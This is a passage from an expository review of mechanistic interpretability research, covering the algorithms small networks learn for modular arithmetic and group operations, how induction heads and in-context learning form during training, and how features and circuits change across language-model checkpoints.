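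The two kinds of network use different algorithms, although both answer correctly on every possible input. In this case, one has to look at a network's logits or internals to tell which algorithm it uses.

The contrast also covers fewer networks than the paper's title suggests. By a strict measure, only 34% of the one-layer transformers and 6–12% of those with two to four layers had circular embeddings. Other networks arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the study of their algorithms for later work.

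### Two accounts of the same networks

Modular addition is one example of a group, which is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them and a way to undo each one. Another example is the set of 120 ways to shuffle five cards, where combining two shuffles means doing one after the other. Chughtai and colleagues trained small networks to name the result of combining two elements. They proposed that the networks use representations, which assign a matrix to every element so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the elements. For elements a and b, the algorithm is:

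1. Look up the matrices for a and b.
2. Multiply them, which gives the matrix for the combined element ab.
3. For each possible answer c, multiply the result by the matrix for the inverse of c and add up the diagonal entries. This sum is the logit, and it is largest when c is ab.

For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the third step gives 2cos(w(a+b−c)), so the Clock is a special case.

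A group has several basic representations, and a network can use any selection of them. In the main five-card network, two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. Removing the part of the MLP's activations that corresponded to the larger one's product matrix raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55. Chughtai and colleagues reported the same algorithm across seven groups and two architectures, with four seeds each. But across 50 seeds on the five-card task, the networks learned different representations and different numbers of them. They also did not consistently learn the best ones, since one representation appeared more often than another of equal size that would have performed better for the same parameter norm. The researchers concluded that weak universality held but strong universality did not.

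Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment with 128 networks for five cards and 100 for six, and reached a different conclusion about the algorithm. In their account, a typical neuron helps to check, for example, whether the card that starts in position 5 ends in position 1. The first shuffle moves that card to a middle position, and the second moves the card in some middle position to position 1. The card that started in position 5 ends there only if the two middle positions are the same. The neuron gives each middle position a number (4, 2, 0, −2 or −4) for the second shuffle and the opposite number for the first, so the two cancel exactly when the positions match. All shuffles that take a given card to a given position form a coset. The answers to 25 such questions identify the combined shuffle, though the networks also use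 other kinds of coset.

ReLU makes each of these neurons an imperfect detector, because it turns negative sums into zero, which is also the signal for a match. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value should therefore help. When Stander and colleagues did this in the trained networks, accuracy stayed at 100% and the loss fell, a result the matrix account does not predict. They also removed every neuron that was not concentrated on cosets, and accuracy dropped in only two of the 128 five-card networks, to 98% and 99%.

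Since the architecture and task were identical, the two teams mostly disagreed about how to describe what the networks learned. Stander and colleagues proved that counting shared cosets of the types they observed produces logits that correlate with those of the matrix algorithm, so much of the earlier evidence fits both accounts. But the teams also disagreed about facts. Chughtai's team reported recovering the product matrices from the activations, whereas Stander and colleagues found no evidence of matrix lookup or multiplication, except for a one-dimensional representation that only separates even shuffles from odd ones.

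Whether circuits appear universal can depend on how they are described. For some types of coset, the same circuit matched one representation in one run and a different one in another, so it would count as two circuits if classified by representation but only one if classified by coset.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* offers a useful way to compare such accounts, by turning each one into a proof of the network's accuracy.

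This 2024 paper starts from the idea that a good explanation should make a network's behaviour quicker to check. For instance, if a neuron is constant on each coset, testing one element per coset is enough. Although the coset account had survived ablations, proofs built on it gave bounds too weak to guarantee anything, because it left too much of each network's behaviour unexplained. The paper's third description gave meaningful bounds for a majority of the trained networks.

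### One algorithm for all the variants

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock, the Pizza and the solutions of plain MLPs are all versions of one algorithm. It is modelled on the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. Modulo 91 (7 × 13), for example, the numbers that leave 3 when divided by 7 form one coset, those that leave 10 when divided by 13 form another, and 10 is the only number in both.

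A prime modulus has no such divisors, but a network can use waves to similar effect. A neuron with a given frequency is active for numbers near the peaks of its wave. These numbers become neighbours if the circle is renumbered so that the wave completes a single cycle. McCracken and colleagues call them an approximate coset. Each frequency narrows down the possible answers, and a few frequencies together identify the correct one. After the renumbering, neurons from all three kinds of network look alike.

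The account also predicts how many frequencies a network needs. If m frequencies are chosen at random for a modulus n, the right answer beats every wrong one by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, whenever

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For n = 113, δ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, the right-hand side is about 3.9, so four frequencies are enough. Nanda's main network used five. For a modulus of one million, twelve would be enough. McCracken and colleagues trained networks on many moduli and found that the number of frequencies grew roughly logarithmically with the modulus. The exception is an MLP with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding, which learns nearly every available frequency.

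They compare their algorithm to a standard search procedure that one programmer implements with a linked list and another with a queue. This seems a fair case for weak universality, but it does not show that Zhong's team was wrong. Both teams accept that the Clock and the Pizza compute their features differently, so whether they count as one algorithm or two depends on how broadly we describe them. The broader description also omits the factor that makes some sums harder for a Pizza, which someone predicting a network's errors would want to know.

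Waves also appear in networks that generate images. In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) used the handwritten letters A to W to represent the numbers 0 to 22. They gave images of two letters to a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise, and trained it to draw the letter for their sum. With one fixed image per letter and 90% of the pairs for training, a one-layer model grokked the task. Its attention weights and values concentrated on four frequencies, and the input to its MLP contained the products of sines and cosines that the Clock requires.

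When each letter had 256 different images, the model did the arithmetic early in the denoising process, then refined the drawing. Kim and colleagues extend the evidence to a very different output and training objective, but their model is still a transformer trained on modular addition, so the result provides little evidence about other tasks.

### Brackets that fit two rules

In modular addition, networks with different algorithms still give the same answers. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, studied a task where the algorithms lead to different answers on new inputs. Their transformers read a sequence of up to 40 brackets and labelled it true or false. Two rules fit the training data:

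- *Equal-count.* The sequence has as many opening brackets as closing ones.
- *Nested.* The counts are equal, and at no point have more brackets closed than opened.

Every training example labelled true had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and was correctly nested, as (()) is. Every example labelled false broke both rules. The researchers then tested the networks on 1,000 sequences such as ))((, which have equal counts but are not correctly nested. A network's score was the share of these it labelled false, so a network that used only the equal-count rule would score 0%, and one that used only the nesting rule would score 100%.

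They trained 270 networks with one, two or three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and three strengths of weight decay. Each combination had 15 runs, from five sets of starting parameters and three data orders. All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on new sequences of the familiar kind, but their scores on the test sequences varied enormously:

| Layers | Networks | Score of 0% | Score of 90% or more | First-symbol rule | All others |
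|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 61 | 0 | 18 | 11 |
| 2 | 90 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 75 |
| 3 | 90 | 5 | 13 | 0 | 72 |

The 18 first-symbol networks labelled a test sequence true if it began with an opening bracket. They cannot have relied on this rule for familiar sequences, because it mislabels half of the false ones. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule comes from a circuit that forms early in training and is later suppressed only on familiar data. Other one-layer networks seemed to use the same rule temporarily during training. All 18 networks were trained without weight decay, which might have removed the circuit.

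The researchers describe rule-following as categorical because networks with similar outputs clustered around the rules. The table suggests that the categories are less clear-cut, since most of the deeper networks followed neither rule closely. Only three of the 270 applied the nesting rule to every test sequence.

Depth and weight decay had the largest effects. One-layer networks never learned nesting, and two-layer networks leaned towards it more than three-layer ones did. Weight decay pushed networks with one or three layers towards equal-count and those with two layers towards nesting, so it does not consistently favour one rule as the simpler. The number of heads made no significant difference. LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, all scored above 60%, so none learned equal-count. With the settings held fixed, changing only the starting parameters or only the data order could shift the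 score by more than 90 percentage points. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) changed the share of networks that learned each rule by reweighting the training data.

Li and colleagues also asked whether a network's rule could be identified from its internals before testing it on unfamiliar sequences. They looked for attention heads that distinguish positions where too many brackets have closed from other positions. Among networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head on familiar data scored above 50% on the unfamiliar sequences. Of all the networks that scored above 50%, 68% had such a head.

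Many of these heads did not help carry out the rule they predicted. Making all attention uniform made networks with one type of head less faithful to nesting, as expected. It made networks with another type more faithful, so those heads had been interfering with the rule. Someone who only compared networks would have mistaken the heads for part of the nesting algorithm. Relying only on ablations might have led them to discard a good predictor.

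A second experiment varied essentially only the seed. Li and colleagues analysed 79 six-layer transformers that turned English statements into questions. The training sentences fit either of two rules, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front or moving the main clause's auxiliary. For "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", the first rule gives a question beginning "Doesn't my dog" and the second gives "Does my dog". All 79 networks were perfect on familiar sentences, but some followed the first rule and others the second. An attention head that focused on the main auxiliary again helped to predict which rule a network had learned, but ablating it barely changed the network's choice.

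## Induction heads and in-context learning followed through training

Researchers can train hundreds of small networks on brackets or modular addition, but language models take far more compute to train, and few of their circuits have a well-documented history. The main exception is the induction circuit, which continues patterns from earlier in the text. If a passage contains "Mrs Dursley" and later "Mrs" again, the circuit raises the logit of "Dursley". Elhage and colleagues found it in 2021 in two-layer models without MLPs. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) argued that it might account for most in-context learning in models of every size. In-context learning means that a model's predictions improve because of earlier text in the prompt, with no change to its parameters.

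### Completing a repeated pattern

Suppose the text so far is A B C A B, where each letter stands for any token. Two attention heads in different layers predict C:

1. At every position, a previous-token head in an earlier layer attends to the position just before and copies that token into the residual stream.
2. An induction head in a later layer forms its query from the current token, B. Its keys come from what the previous-token head wrote, so the query matches a position that has B as its predecessor.
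3. The induction head copies the token at the matching position to the output, which raises the logit of C.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | B | C | A | B |
| Predecessor in the stream | none | A | B | C | A |

Only position 3 has B as its predecessor. A single layer cannot normally find this position, because a head scores each position from the token there and the current token, and nothing at position 3 would yet indicate that B came before C. The procedure works for any tokens, so researchers can test for it with random ones, which a model cannot predict from its knowledge of language.

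In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a variant of the circuit in which the earlier head passes on the position of the previous B and the induction head moves one place forward. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves that a two-layer circuit can also use partial matches of the recent context. With very large attention weights, the circuit counts only what followed exact matches, but with smaller ones it also gives some weight to positions where less of the context matches.

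### One window in training

Olsson and colleagues analysed 34 transformers at many checkpoints, the largest with 13 billion parameters. To find induction heads, they gave each model a sequence of random tokens followed by the same sequence again. A head's prefix-matching score is the average share of its attention on the token an induction head should attend to (C in the example). To count as an induction head, a head must also raise that token's logit.

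They measured in-context learning by comparing predictions late and early in the context:

in-context learning score = loss at token 500 − loss at token 50

A more negative score means the model gains more from the additional text. Early in training, the gain was less than 0.15. It rose to about 0.4 between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training and stayed there. A gain of 0.4 corresponds to giving the right token roughly 1.5 times the probability. Induction heads formed in the same window. The loss curve also showed a small bump, a short stretch of steeper improvement. For large models, this came perhaps 1–2% of the way through training. A one-layer model showed none of these changes.

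The models also began to make the mistakes expected from induction heads. On the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, they became better at completing "Dursleys", which had appeared earlier, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. These mistakes are more convincing evidence than the timing alone, since a general improvement would not explain why the models got worse at "Potter".

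Two Pythia models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, developed in a similar way. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) reports that their previous-token behaviour rose first, from 0.37 to 0.95 between training steps 512 and 1,000. Induction followed within the same window of 1 to 4 billion tokens. This order makes sense because an induction head needs a previous-token head to supply the predecessors it matches.

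Still, the two changes could coincide without one causing the other. Olsson and colleagues had only about 15 checkpoints for each large model. They also suggested that both changes might result from the layers learning at this point to use each other's outputs, which would make induction heads and many other mechanisms possible at once. The constant score is also less informative than it looks, because large models gain most of their advantage over small ones within the first ten tokens and so start from a lower loss at token 50. Reducing that loss by another 0.4 may well require additional mechanisms.

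### Changing when the heads can form

To test for causation, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that induction became easier. In their "smeared-key" models, each head mixes the key at position j with the key at the position before:

new kⱼ = s kⱼ + (1 − s) kⱼ₋₁

Training sets s, a number between 0 and 1, separately for each head. When s is low, the key at C mostly describes B, so one head can find C without an earlier layer. If induction heads cause the improvement in in-context learning, a one-layer model should now show it, and a two-layer model might show it sooner. Both predictions were correct.

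The smeared-key experiment gives better evidence than ablation about why in-context learning appears when it does. Smeared keys change what the network can learn from the start of training, and the improvement in in-context learning shifted along with the formation of the heads. Ablating a head in a finished model shows whether the model relies on it at that checkpoint, but the rest of the model may have come to depend on the head long after in-context learning appeared. The one-layer result also counts against the suggested common cause, because a one-layer model has no second attention layer to combine with the first.

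The test does not perfectly isolate the effect of induction heads, because smeared keys make it easier to learn anything that depends on the previous token. Olsson and colleagues concluded only that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for greatly improved in-context learning, and that bigger models might use other mechanisms too. Later researchers have also reweighted or removed the training data that help these heads form.

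*What Survives the Reset* (2026) changed when induction heads formed by starting language models from the body of a "donor" network already trained on other data. With an English donor, the model formed induction heads earlier than a model trained from scratch. While only the model with the donor had these heads, its advantage in perplexity, a measure of prediction error, reached about 30%. The advantage mostly disappeared as the other model formed its own heads, between about 15 and 30 million words of training. A donor trained on artificial bracket sequences gave an advantage of about 15% before any model had induction heads, so a donor can also help in ways that don't depend on them.

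The same experiment shows how much the location of these heads depends on the starting parameters. Across three seeds, models trained from scratch had strong induction heads at 12 of 144 sites, and no site was strong in all three. With the same English donor, the three models had strong induction heads at only four sites, three of which were common to all of them. This fits weak universality well, because the algorithm recurred while its location was arbitrary.

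### Small models and large ones

For small models, Olsson and colleagues could also ablate heads at every checkpoint. In those without MLPs, almost all in-context learning appeared to come from induction heads. MLPs make ablations harder to interpret, because removing a head can disrupt neurons that had merely adapted to its usual output. Full sets of ablations on the large models would have cost too much. The researchers graded their evidence as follows:

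| Claim about induction heads | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They do some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They do most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The grade in the bottom right corner of the table seems generous, because the only evidence for large models is the timing, a few examples, and their similarity to small models.

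In the 13-billion-parameter model, one head helped with translation. While the model processed a German sentence, the head attended to the word that should come next in the English or French version. Another head handled lines such as "March fish: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. It put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right category. Both heads also passed the test with random tokens. Induction heads can therefore match meanings as well as exact words, but a few examples cannot show how much of a model's in-context learning works this way.

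### Three parts behind one sharp change

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, investigated why induction heads form suddenly during training. They trained two-layer transformers without MLPs on a labelling task. The network received two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, then one of the characters again, and had to give the matching label. The labels changed at random from one sequence to the next, so the network had to use the context and could not rely on memorised labels.

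The network soon learned to choose one of the two labels in the context, which gave it 50% accuracy. Accuracy stayed at that level for a long time, then rose sharply to 99.99% as induction heads formed.

A simplified version of the researchers' mathematical model shows how this can happen. Suppose a network must learn three numbers whose product is 1, with a loss of ½(1 − abc)². Gradient descent changes a at the rate

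da/dt = bc(1 − abc)

If all three numbers start at 0.1, this rate is only about 0.01. Each number grows slowly until the others have grown, so the loss stays nearly flat and then falls quickly. If b and c are already 1, the rate starts at 0.9 and a approaches 1 without a plateau.

The researchers looked for parts of the induction circuit that behave like a, b and c. They used clamping, which means fixing some activations at their ideal values throughout training while the network learns the rest. With a single head active in the second layer, they got these results:

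| Clamped part | Course of the loss |
|---|---|
| None | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 steps |
| Attention to the previous token | Much the same |
| The whole previous-token step | Sharper drop, about 75,000 steps |
| The previous-token step and matching | Smooth decline |
| Copying | Small plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 steps |
| The previous-token step and copying | Nearly smooth decline |

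Singh and colleagues concluded that three parts mainly determine the sharp change during training: passing on the previous token, matching the query to the right key, and copying the label. Researchers had mostly assumed that copying was easy. A progress measure for the previous-token pattern alone would not have shown the role of copying, and clamping that pattern changed little.

The three parts also help to explain delays in learning. The network took longer to learn matching when there were more kinds of character, and longer to learn copying when there were more possible labels, but neither change slowed the other part. The researchers suggested that a larger vocabulary might delay induction heads in language models, though they did not test this. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) found that a longer context also delays induction heads.

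When all eight heads in the second layer could learn, several became induction heads and their contributions added up. Keeping only the strongest head gave an accuracy of about 98%, and so did removing only that head. Removing any other head had almost no effect. Each head could also learn the task alone if the researchers disabled the others from the start, but it took longer. The extra heads therefore speed up learning even though the finished network can do without them.

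These networks were trained without dropout, the suspected cause of the backup heads in GPT-2 small. Redundancy can evidently arise without dropout, although dropout could still have caused it in GPT-2.

### Data that favour in-context learning

A model trained on ordinary text does not have to rely on context, since most words keep their meanings from one document to the next. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, studied when in-context learning appears anyway. They gave transformers eight labelled images of characters, followed by another image to label. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so a network could memorise the labels, which they called in-weights learning, or look for the answer in the context.

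Two tests distinguished in-context learning from memorisation. The first used new characters with the labels 0 and 1 assigned at random, so a network could exceed 50% accuracy only by using the context. The second used familiar characters, but the one to label did not appear in the context, so only memorised labels could help.

Several properties of the training data favoured in-context learning:

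- *Burstiness.* The character to label appeared three times in the context, much as a rare name tends to recur within one article.
- *Many rare classes.* In-context learning improved as the number of characters rose from 100 to 1,600, and again at 12,800.
- *Changing labels.* A character could have several labels in different sequences, but kept one label within a sequence.
- *Variation within a class.* Different people's drawings of the same character made memorising harder.

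Burstiness and a large number of classes were both necessary for in-context learning in these experiments. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) summarises the wider evidence more cautiously, saying that without such properties in-context learning takes much longer to appear or never does.

As in-context learning improved, in-weights learning usually got worse. Language models do both, and skewed frequencies may help to explain how. Chan and colleagues set the frequency of the class with rank x proportional to 1/x^α, so with α = 1, the tenth most common class appears a tenth as often as the most common. At this value, which is close to the exponent for natural languages, the transformer memorised common characters and used the context for new ones. It relied on the context alone when there was no skew, and lost in-context learning when there was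 too much.

The data alone were not sufficient, since recurrent networks of the same size never did better than chance on the new characters. An induction head must compare the current token with many earlier positions. Attention does this directly, whereas a recurrent network must carry the relevant pairs forward in its state. This may explain the failure, although Chan and colleagues left the reason open.

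### In-context learning that fades

Chan and colleagues stopped most runs at around 500,000 steps. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, continued to as many as 50 million. In-context learning rose, peaked and then slowly disappeared, while in-weights learning improved. The training loss kept falling, so it did not reveal the change. In-context learning disappeared even though every training sequence contained the character to label, which meant the context was always enough to solve the task.

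Making the network deeper did not prevent this, but more classes and moderately skewed frequencies postponed it. With the right amount of L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights much as weight decay does, in-context learning persisted until training ended.

In a sense, this is grokking in reverse, because a specialised solution replaces a more general one. Varma's theory of circuit efficiency fits the effect of regularisation. If the in-context circuit needs smaller weights, a penalty on weights should preserve it. The penalty did preserve it, but also eliminated nearly all in-weights learning.

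The researchers suspected that the two solutions compete for space in the residual stream. Wider networks lost in-context learning more slowly. Penalising only the weights of the MLPs, where networks seem to store much of what they memorise, also helped preserve it, but penalising only the attention layers did not. The researchers suggested that memorising eventually wins because attention never makes an exact match, so a fully memorised answer can reach a slightly lower loss.

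*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) argues that the strategies help each other as well as compete. In its experiments, in-context learning persisted when the image to label matched one in the context. This fits the idea that imperfect matches are part of why in-context learning fades.

*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) offers an explanation that does not involve competition. In its theory, the general solution is approximately a simplified version of the memorising one, much as the first few terms of a series approximate a complicated curve. A network that is starting to memorise its training tasks learns the simple terms first, so for a while it behaves as if it had generalised. In-context learning then fades because the network fits the training data more closely.

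Singh and colleagues did not test large language models, so these results do not show that such models lose in-context learning. Natural text also has the large vocabulary and skewed frequencies that postponed the loss in their experiments.

### From induction heads to function-vector heads

In language models, some induction heads change their function during training. The evidence comes from few-shot prompts, which give a model several examples of a task and then a new case. A prompt might pair "hot" with "cold" and "tall" with "short", then ask for the counterpart of "big", which the model can't get by copying an earlier answer. In 2023, researchers found heads whose outputs seem to represent the task itself, in this case giving the opposite. Adding these outputs, called function vectors, to the model's activations on another prompt can make it perform the task even if that prompt has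 no useful examples. The heads that produce function vectors are called function-vector heads.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared them with induction heads in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They found function-vector heads by activation patching. They shuffled the answers in a prompt so that the examples no longer showed the task, then replaced one head's output with its average over correct prompts:

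function-vector score = P(right answer, patched) − P(right answer, shuffled)

In seven models, none of the top 2% of heads by function-vector score were also in the top 2% by induction score. In the others, the overlap was 5–15%. Yet each group also scored higher than most heads on the other measure, which can make ablation results misleading. Removing induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy. But in models with over a billion parameters, removing induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads reduced accuracy no more than removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced accuracy considerably.

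This seems to contradict Olsson's team because the two studies measured different things. When Yin and Steinhardt measured the difference in loss between tokens 50 and 500, they found that induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with over 345 million parameters, although the gap narrowed with size. Induction clearly helps a model predict the next word of a long document, where names and phrases often repeat, whereas few-shot tasks mostly require the model to work out a rule.

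Induction heads also appeared earlier than function-vector heads. In seven Pythia models, they emerged at around step 1,000 of 143,000, while function-vector heads emerged at around step 16,000 and strengthened gradually. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores early on, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the opposite direction, and suggested that induction helps models learn the more complex function-vector mechanism. Alternatively, these heads may do both jobs, and their induction scores may fall only because they come to attend to other things as well.

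The stepping-stone account is plausible but unproven. The researchers had only eight checkpoints per model, and some function-vector heads never had high induction scores. They proposed removing induction heads during training to see whether function-vector heads still form. Few-shot accuracy also began to improve around when induction heads appeared, long before function-vector heads were strong, so something other than strong function-vector heads must explain the early gains.

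Later results support a role for induction heads in in-context learning, but not an exclusive one. According to *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026), Crosbie and Shutova found that ablating the top induction heads substantially reduced performance on language and pattern-recognition tasks. Yin and Steinhardt argue that such results are partly due to heads that also carry function vectors.

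*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) removed only the strongest induction head from small open models and measured how well they could still complete copied sequences. Removing the head clearly impaired three models, including two from the Pythia family, but the effect was weak or statistically insignificant in the GPT-2 family. In the smallest Pythia model, removing the MLP in the same layer did more damage than removing the head, so even copying depends on more than the head. Removing one head probably also understates the combined effect of induction heads, because Singh's team found redundancy among them.

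Their importance also depends on how much text comes before the prediction. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) ablated induction heads and function-vector heads and measured the damage across a context of 4,096 tokens. Beyond the first few tokens, removing function-vector heads did more harm early in the context, but that harm levelled off, while the harm from removing induction heads kept growing and eventually became larger. Models that had gained layers during training, or that ran the same layers repeatedly, relied on induction heads more than an ordinary model did, both for few-shot tasks and for predicting later tokens.

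## Tracking many structures across the checkpoints of language models

Induction heads are easy to follow through training because a test with repeated random tokens identifies them at any checkpoint, but most of what a language model learns has no such test. To find out when other features and circuits form, researchers need checkpoints from real training runs and a way to decide whether structures at different checkpoints are the same.

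### The public checkpoints

Most of this work uses Pythia, a suite of ten models from the research group EleutherAI. The models have 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and each was trained on 300 billion tokens of mostly English text, in 143,000 steps of about 2.1 million tokens. Every model comes with 154 checkpoints: step 0, then steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, then every thousandth step. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine more seeds for each of five sizes up to 410 million parameters, bringing the total for those sizes to 50 runs. OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, covers longer training. Its 1-billion-parameter model was trained on 3 trillion tokens.

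The spacing of the checkpoints makes it hard to tell whether a change was sudden. Much changes in Pythia models around step 1,000, but there are no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000, so a change spread evenly over those 488 steps would look like a jump.

### One dictionary for many checkpoints

Researchers could train a separate sparse autoencoder (SAE) at each checkpoint, but nothing would link the features of one SAE to those of the next. The direction that represents a property may rotate during training. Two SAEs trained on the same finished network can also learn mostly different features, as the experiment on Llama 3 8B showed, so many features would seem to appear or disappear between checkpoints only because the SAEs differed.

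A crosscoder avoids this by learning one dictionary for all the checkpoints at once. Anthropic researchers introduced the method in 2024 to compare layers, and Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, applied it to 32 checkpoints of Pythia. They ran the same text through all 32 versions of a model and trained the crosscoder on the activations aₜ from each checkpoint t:

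f = σ(Σₜ Eₜaₜ + b)

âₜ = Dₜf + cₜ

loss = Σₜ ‖aₜ − âₜ‖² + λ Σₜ Σᵢ Ω(fᵢ‖dᵢₜ‖)

All checkpoints share the feature activations f, and σ sets the weak ones to zero. Each checkpoint has its own decoder Dₜ, whose column dᵢₜ is the direction of feature i at checkpoint t. Ω penalises active features. If feature i does not help to reconstruct the activations at checkpoint t, a long vector dᵢₜ would increase the penalty without improving the reconstruction, so training shrinks it almost to zero. The length of dᵢₜ therefore shows how the feature's strength changes across checkpoints.

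To check this, the researchers trained separate probes to detect each feature from each checkpoint's activations. Probe error tended to be smaller when the feature's vector was longer, with an average correlation of −0.87 between the two. This supports the method, but a long vector does not prove that the model had learned anything, since dictionaries also find readable features in untrained networks.

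### Which features form first

Many features already existed at step 0, and they made up the majority in the first two layers of Pythia-160M. In the middle layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, these features weakened suddenly around step 128, recovered and then slowly decayed. The features in the other large group started to form around step 1,000, some abruptly and others gradually.

Most features in the second group lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints, which is close to the maximum because only 21 of the 32 checkpoints (66%) come from step 1,000 or later. The features' directions changed so much around step 1,000 that the directions before and after were nearly perpendicular. They then rotated much more slowly. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) reports a similar pattern in two Pythia models, where features appeared, disappeared and reorganised about 40 times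 faster in the first 1% of training than afterwards.

In Pythia-6.9B, features that respond to the previous token appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features, which respond to a repeated token and help predict what followed it earlier, mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000, as did features that depend on the wider context. Induction heads form in Pythia around step 1,000, so the general copying mechanism seems to come well before most of these features. More complex features tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.31, so complexity accounted for about a tenth of the variation in timing. This result covers just 100 features, and a language model assigned their complexity scores.

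The total loss falls fastest before most of the new features exist. Ge and colleagues found that during this period the model's predictions come to match the frequencies of single tokens and of token pairs. The loss approaches the lowest value possible for a model that uses only those frequencies. Features that appear later account for further, slower improvement.

The presence of a feature does not show that the model uses it for a given task. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, therefore estimated how much removing each feature would harm subject–verb agreement at each checkpoint, then divided by the total across checkpoints:

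relative effect at checkpoint c = |effect at c| / Σ |effect at each checkpoint|

The researchers compared checkpoints of Pythia-1B after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens. The influence of a feature for the word ending "-ists" faded, with relative effects of 0.45, 0.41 and 0.14. A feature for plural nouns that describe people, such as "students" and "bloggers", had relative effects of 0.02, 0.68 and 0.30. This fits their view that models move from particular tokens towards broader grammatical categories, though the evidence is hand-labelled examples from the ten most influential features at each checkpoint.

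They found that OLMo's accuracy on agreement mostly levelled off after 33 billion tokens, but its activations continued to change up to 3 trillion. Measuring only accuracy would have missed these later changes.

### Circuits that survive a change of heads

When a different attention head takes over part of a task, the algorithm may or may not have changed. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, looked for circuits throughout the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Their four tasks included indirect object identification and Greater-Than. At each checkpoint, they used EAP-IG to find the smallest circuit that achieved at least 80% of the model's performance.

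The types of attention head known from GPT-2 appeared after similar amounts of training in models of every size. Name movers formed after 2 to 8 billion tokens of training, just before or while the models learned to identify indirect objects. Beyond a certain size, larger models did not learn this task any sooner, and those with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters learned it at about the same pace as the one with 160 million.

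Individual heads were much less stable. In Pythia-160M, a head in layer 4 became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. Successor heads promote the next item in a series, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". Late in training, the main successor head lost this behaviour just as a head in the last layer gained it, and the model's performance hardly changed.

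To see whether the algorithm had changed, the researchers worked out the indirect object circuit at the end of training and divided it into three steps. Induction and duplicate token heads inform the S-inhibition heads, these direct the name movers, and the name movers and copy suppression heads set the logits. For each step they used path patching to calculate

importance = effect of the expected heads / effect of all heads that could feed the step

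The scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step. They stayed fairly steady once the circuit had formed, even when heads changed roles.

This is good evidence that the three-step description still holds when different heads carry out the steps. It is weaker evidence that nothing else changed, because the scores only measure the algorithm found at the end of training, and a score of 50% means other heads account for half of the effect. The models also differed in some details. For example, Pythia-160M used no duplicate token heads, unlike larger models.

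The full lists of components changed more, and the circuit for choosing "he" or "she" shifted considerably even late in training. Some of this turnover may be noise, because circuit searches on a single finished model also give different results when researchers redraw the prompts, and this study used only 70 prompts for indirect objects. The changes in individual heads are more convincing because the researchers measured what each head did, not only whether the search selected it.

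### Facts that arrive after a plateau

Factual recall is a case where a model changes internally before its performance improves. Barez and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Zucchet and colleagues in which a model's knowledge of facts stopped improving for a while. During this plateau, the model formed attention-based circuits for recalling the facts, and its performance then rose quickly. Tests of the model's answers alone would have shown no progress while the circuits were forming.

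Models that continue training on new facts may go through a different pair of stages. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) reports that the connections in a recall circuit change rapidly at first, then settle while training refines the circuit's computations. The middle and deep layers learn to extract a fact before the lower layers develop richer representations of its subject. New facts also fit into the model's circuits more efficiently when they are related to facts it has already learned.

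### The same timetable from different seeds

A sequence observed in one run might be an accident of its random seed. Van der Wal and colleagues tested this on the 50 PolyPythias runs, using multiple-choice questions and probes for seven kinds of information, including parts of speech and sentiment. In nearly all runs, the probes began to improve around step 1,000 and mostly levelled off by step 10,000. Only two runs were clear outliers, both of the 410-million-parameter model, and the loss spiked in both.

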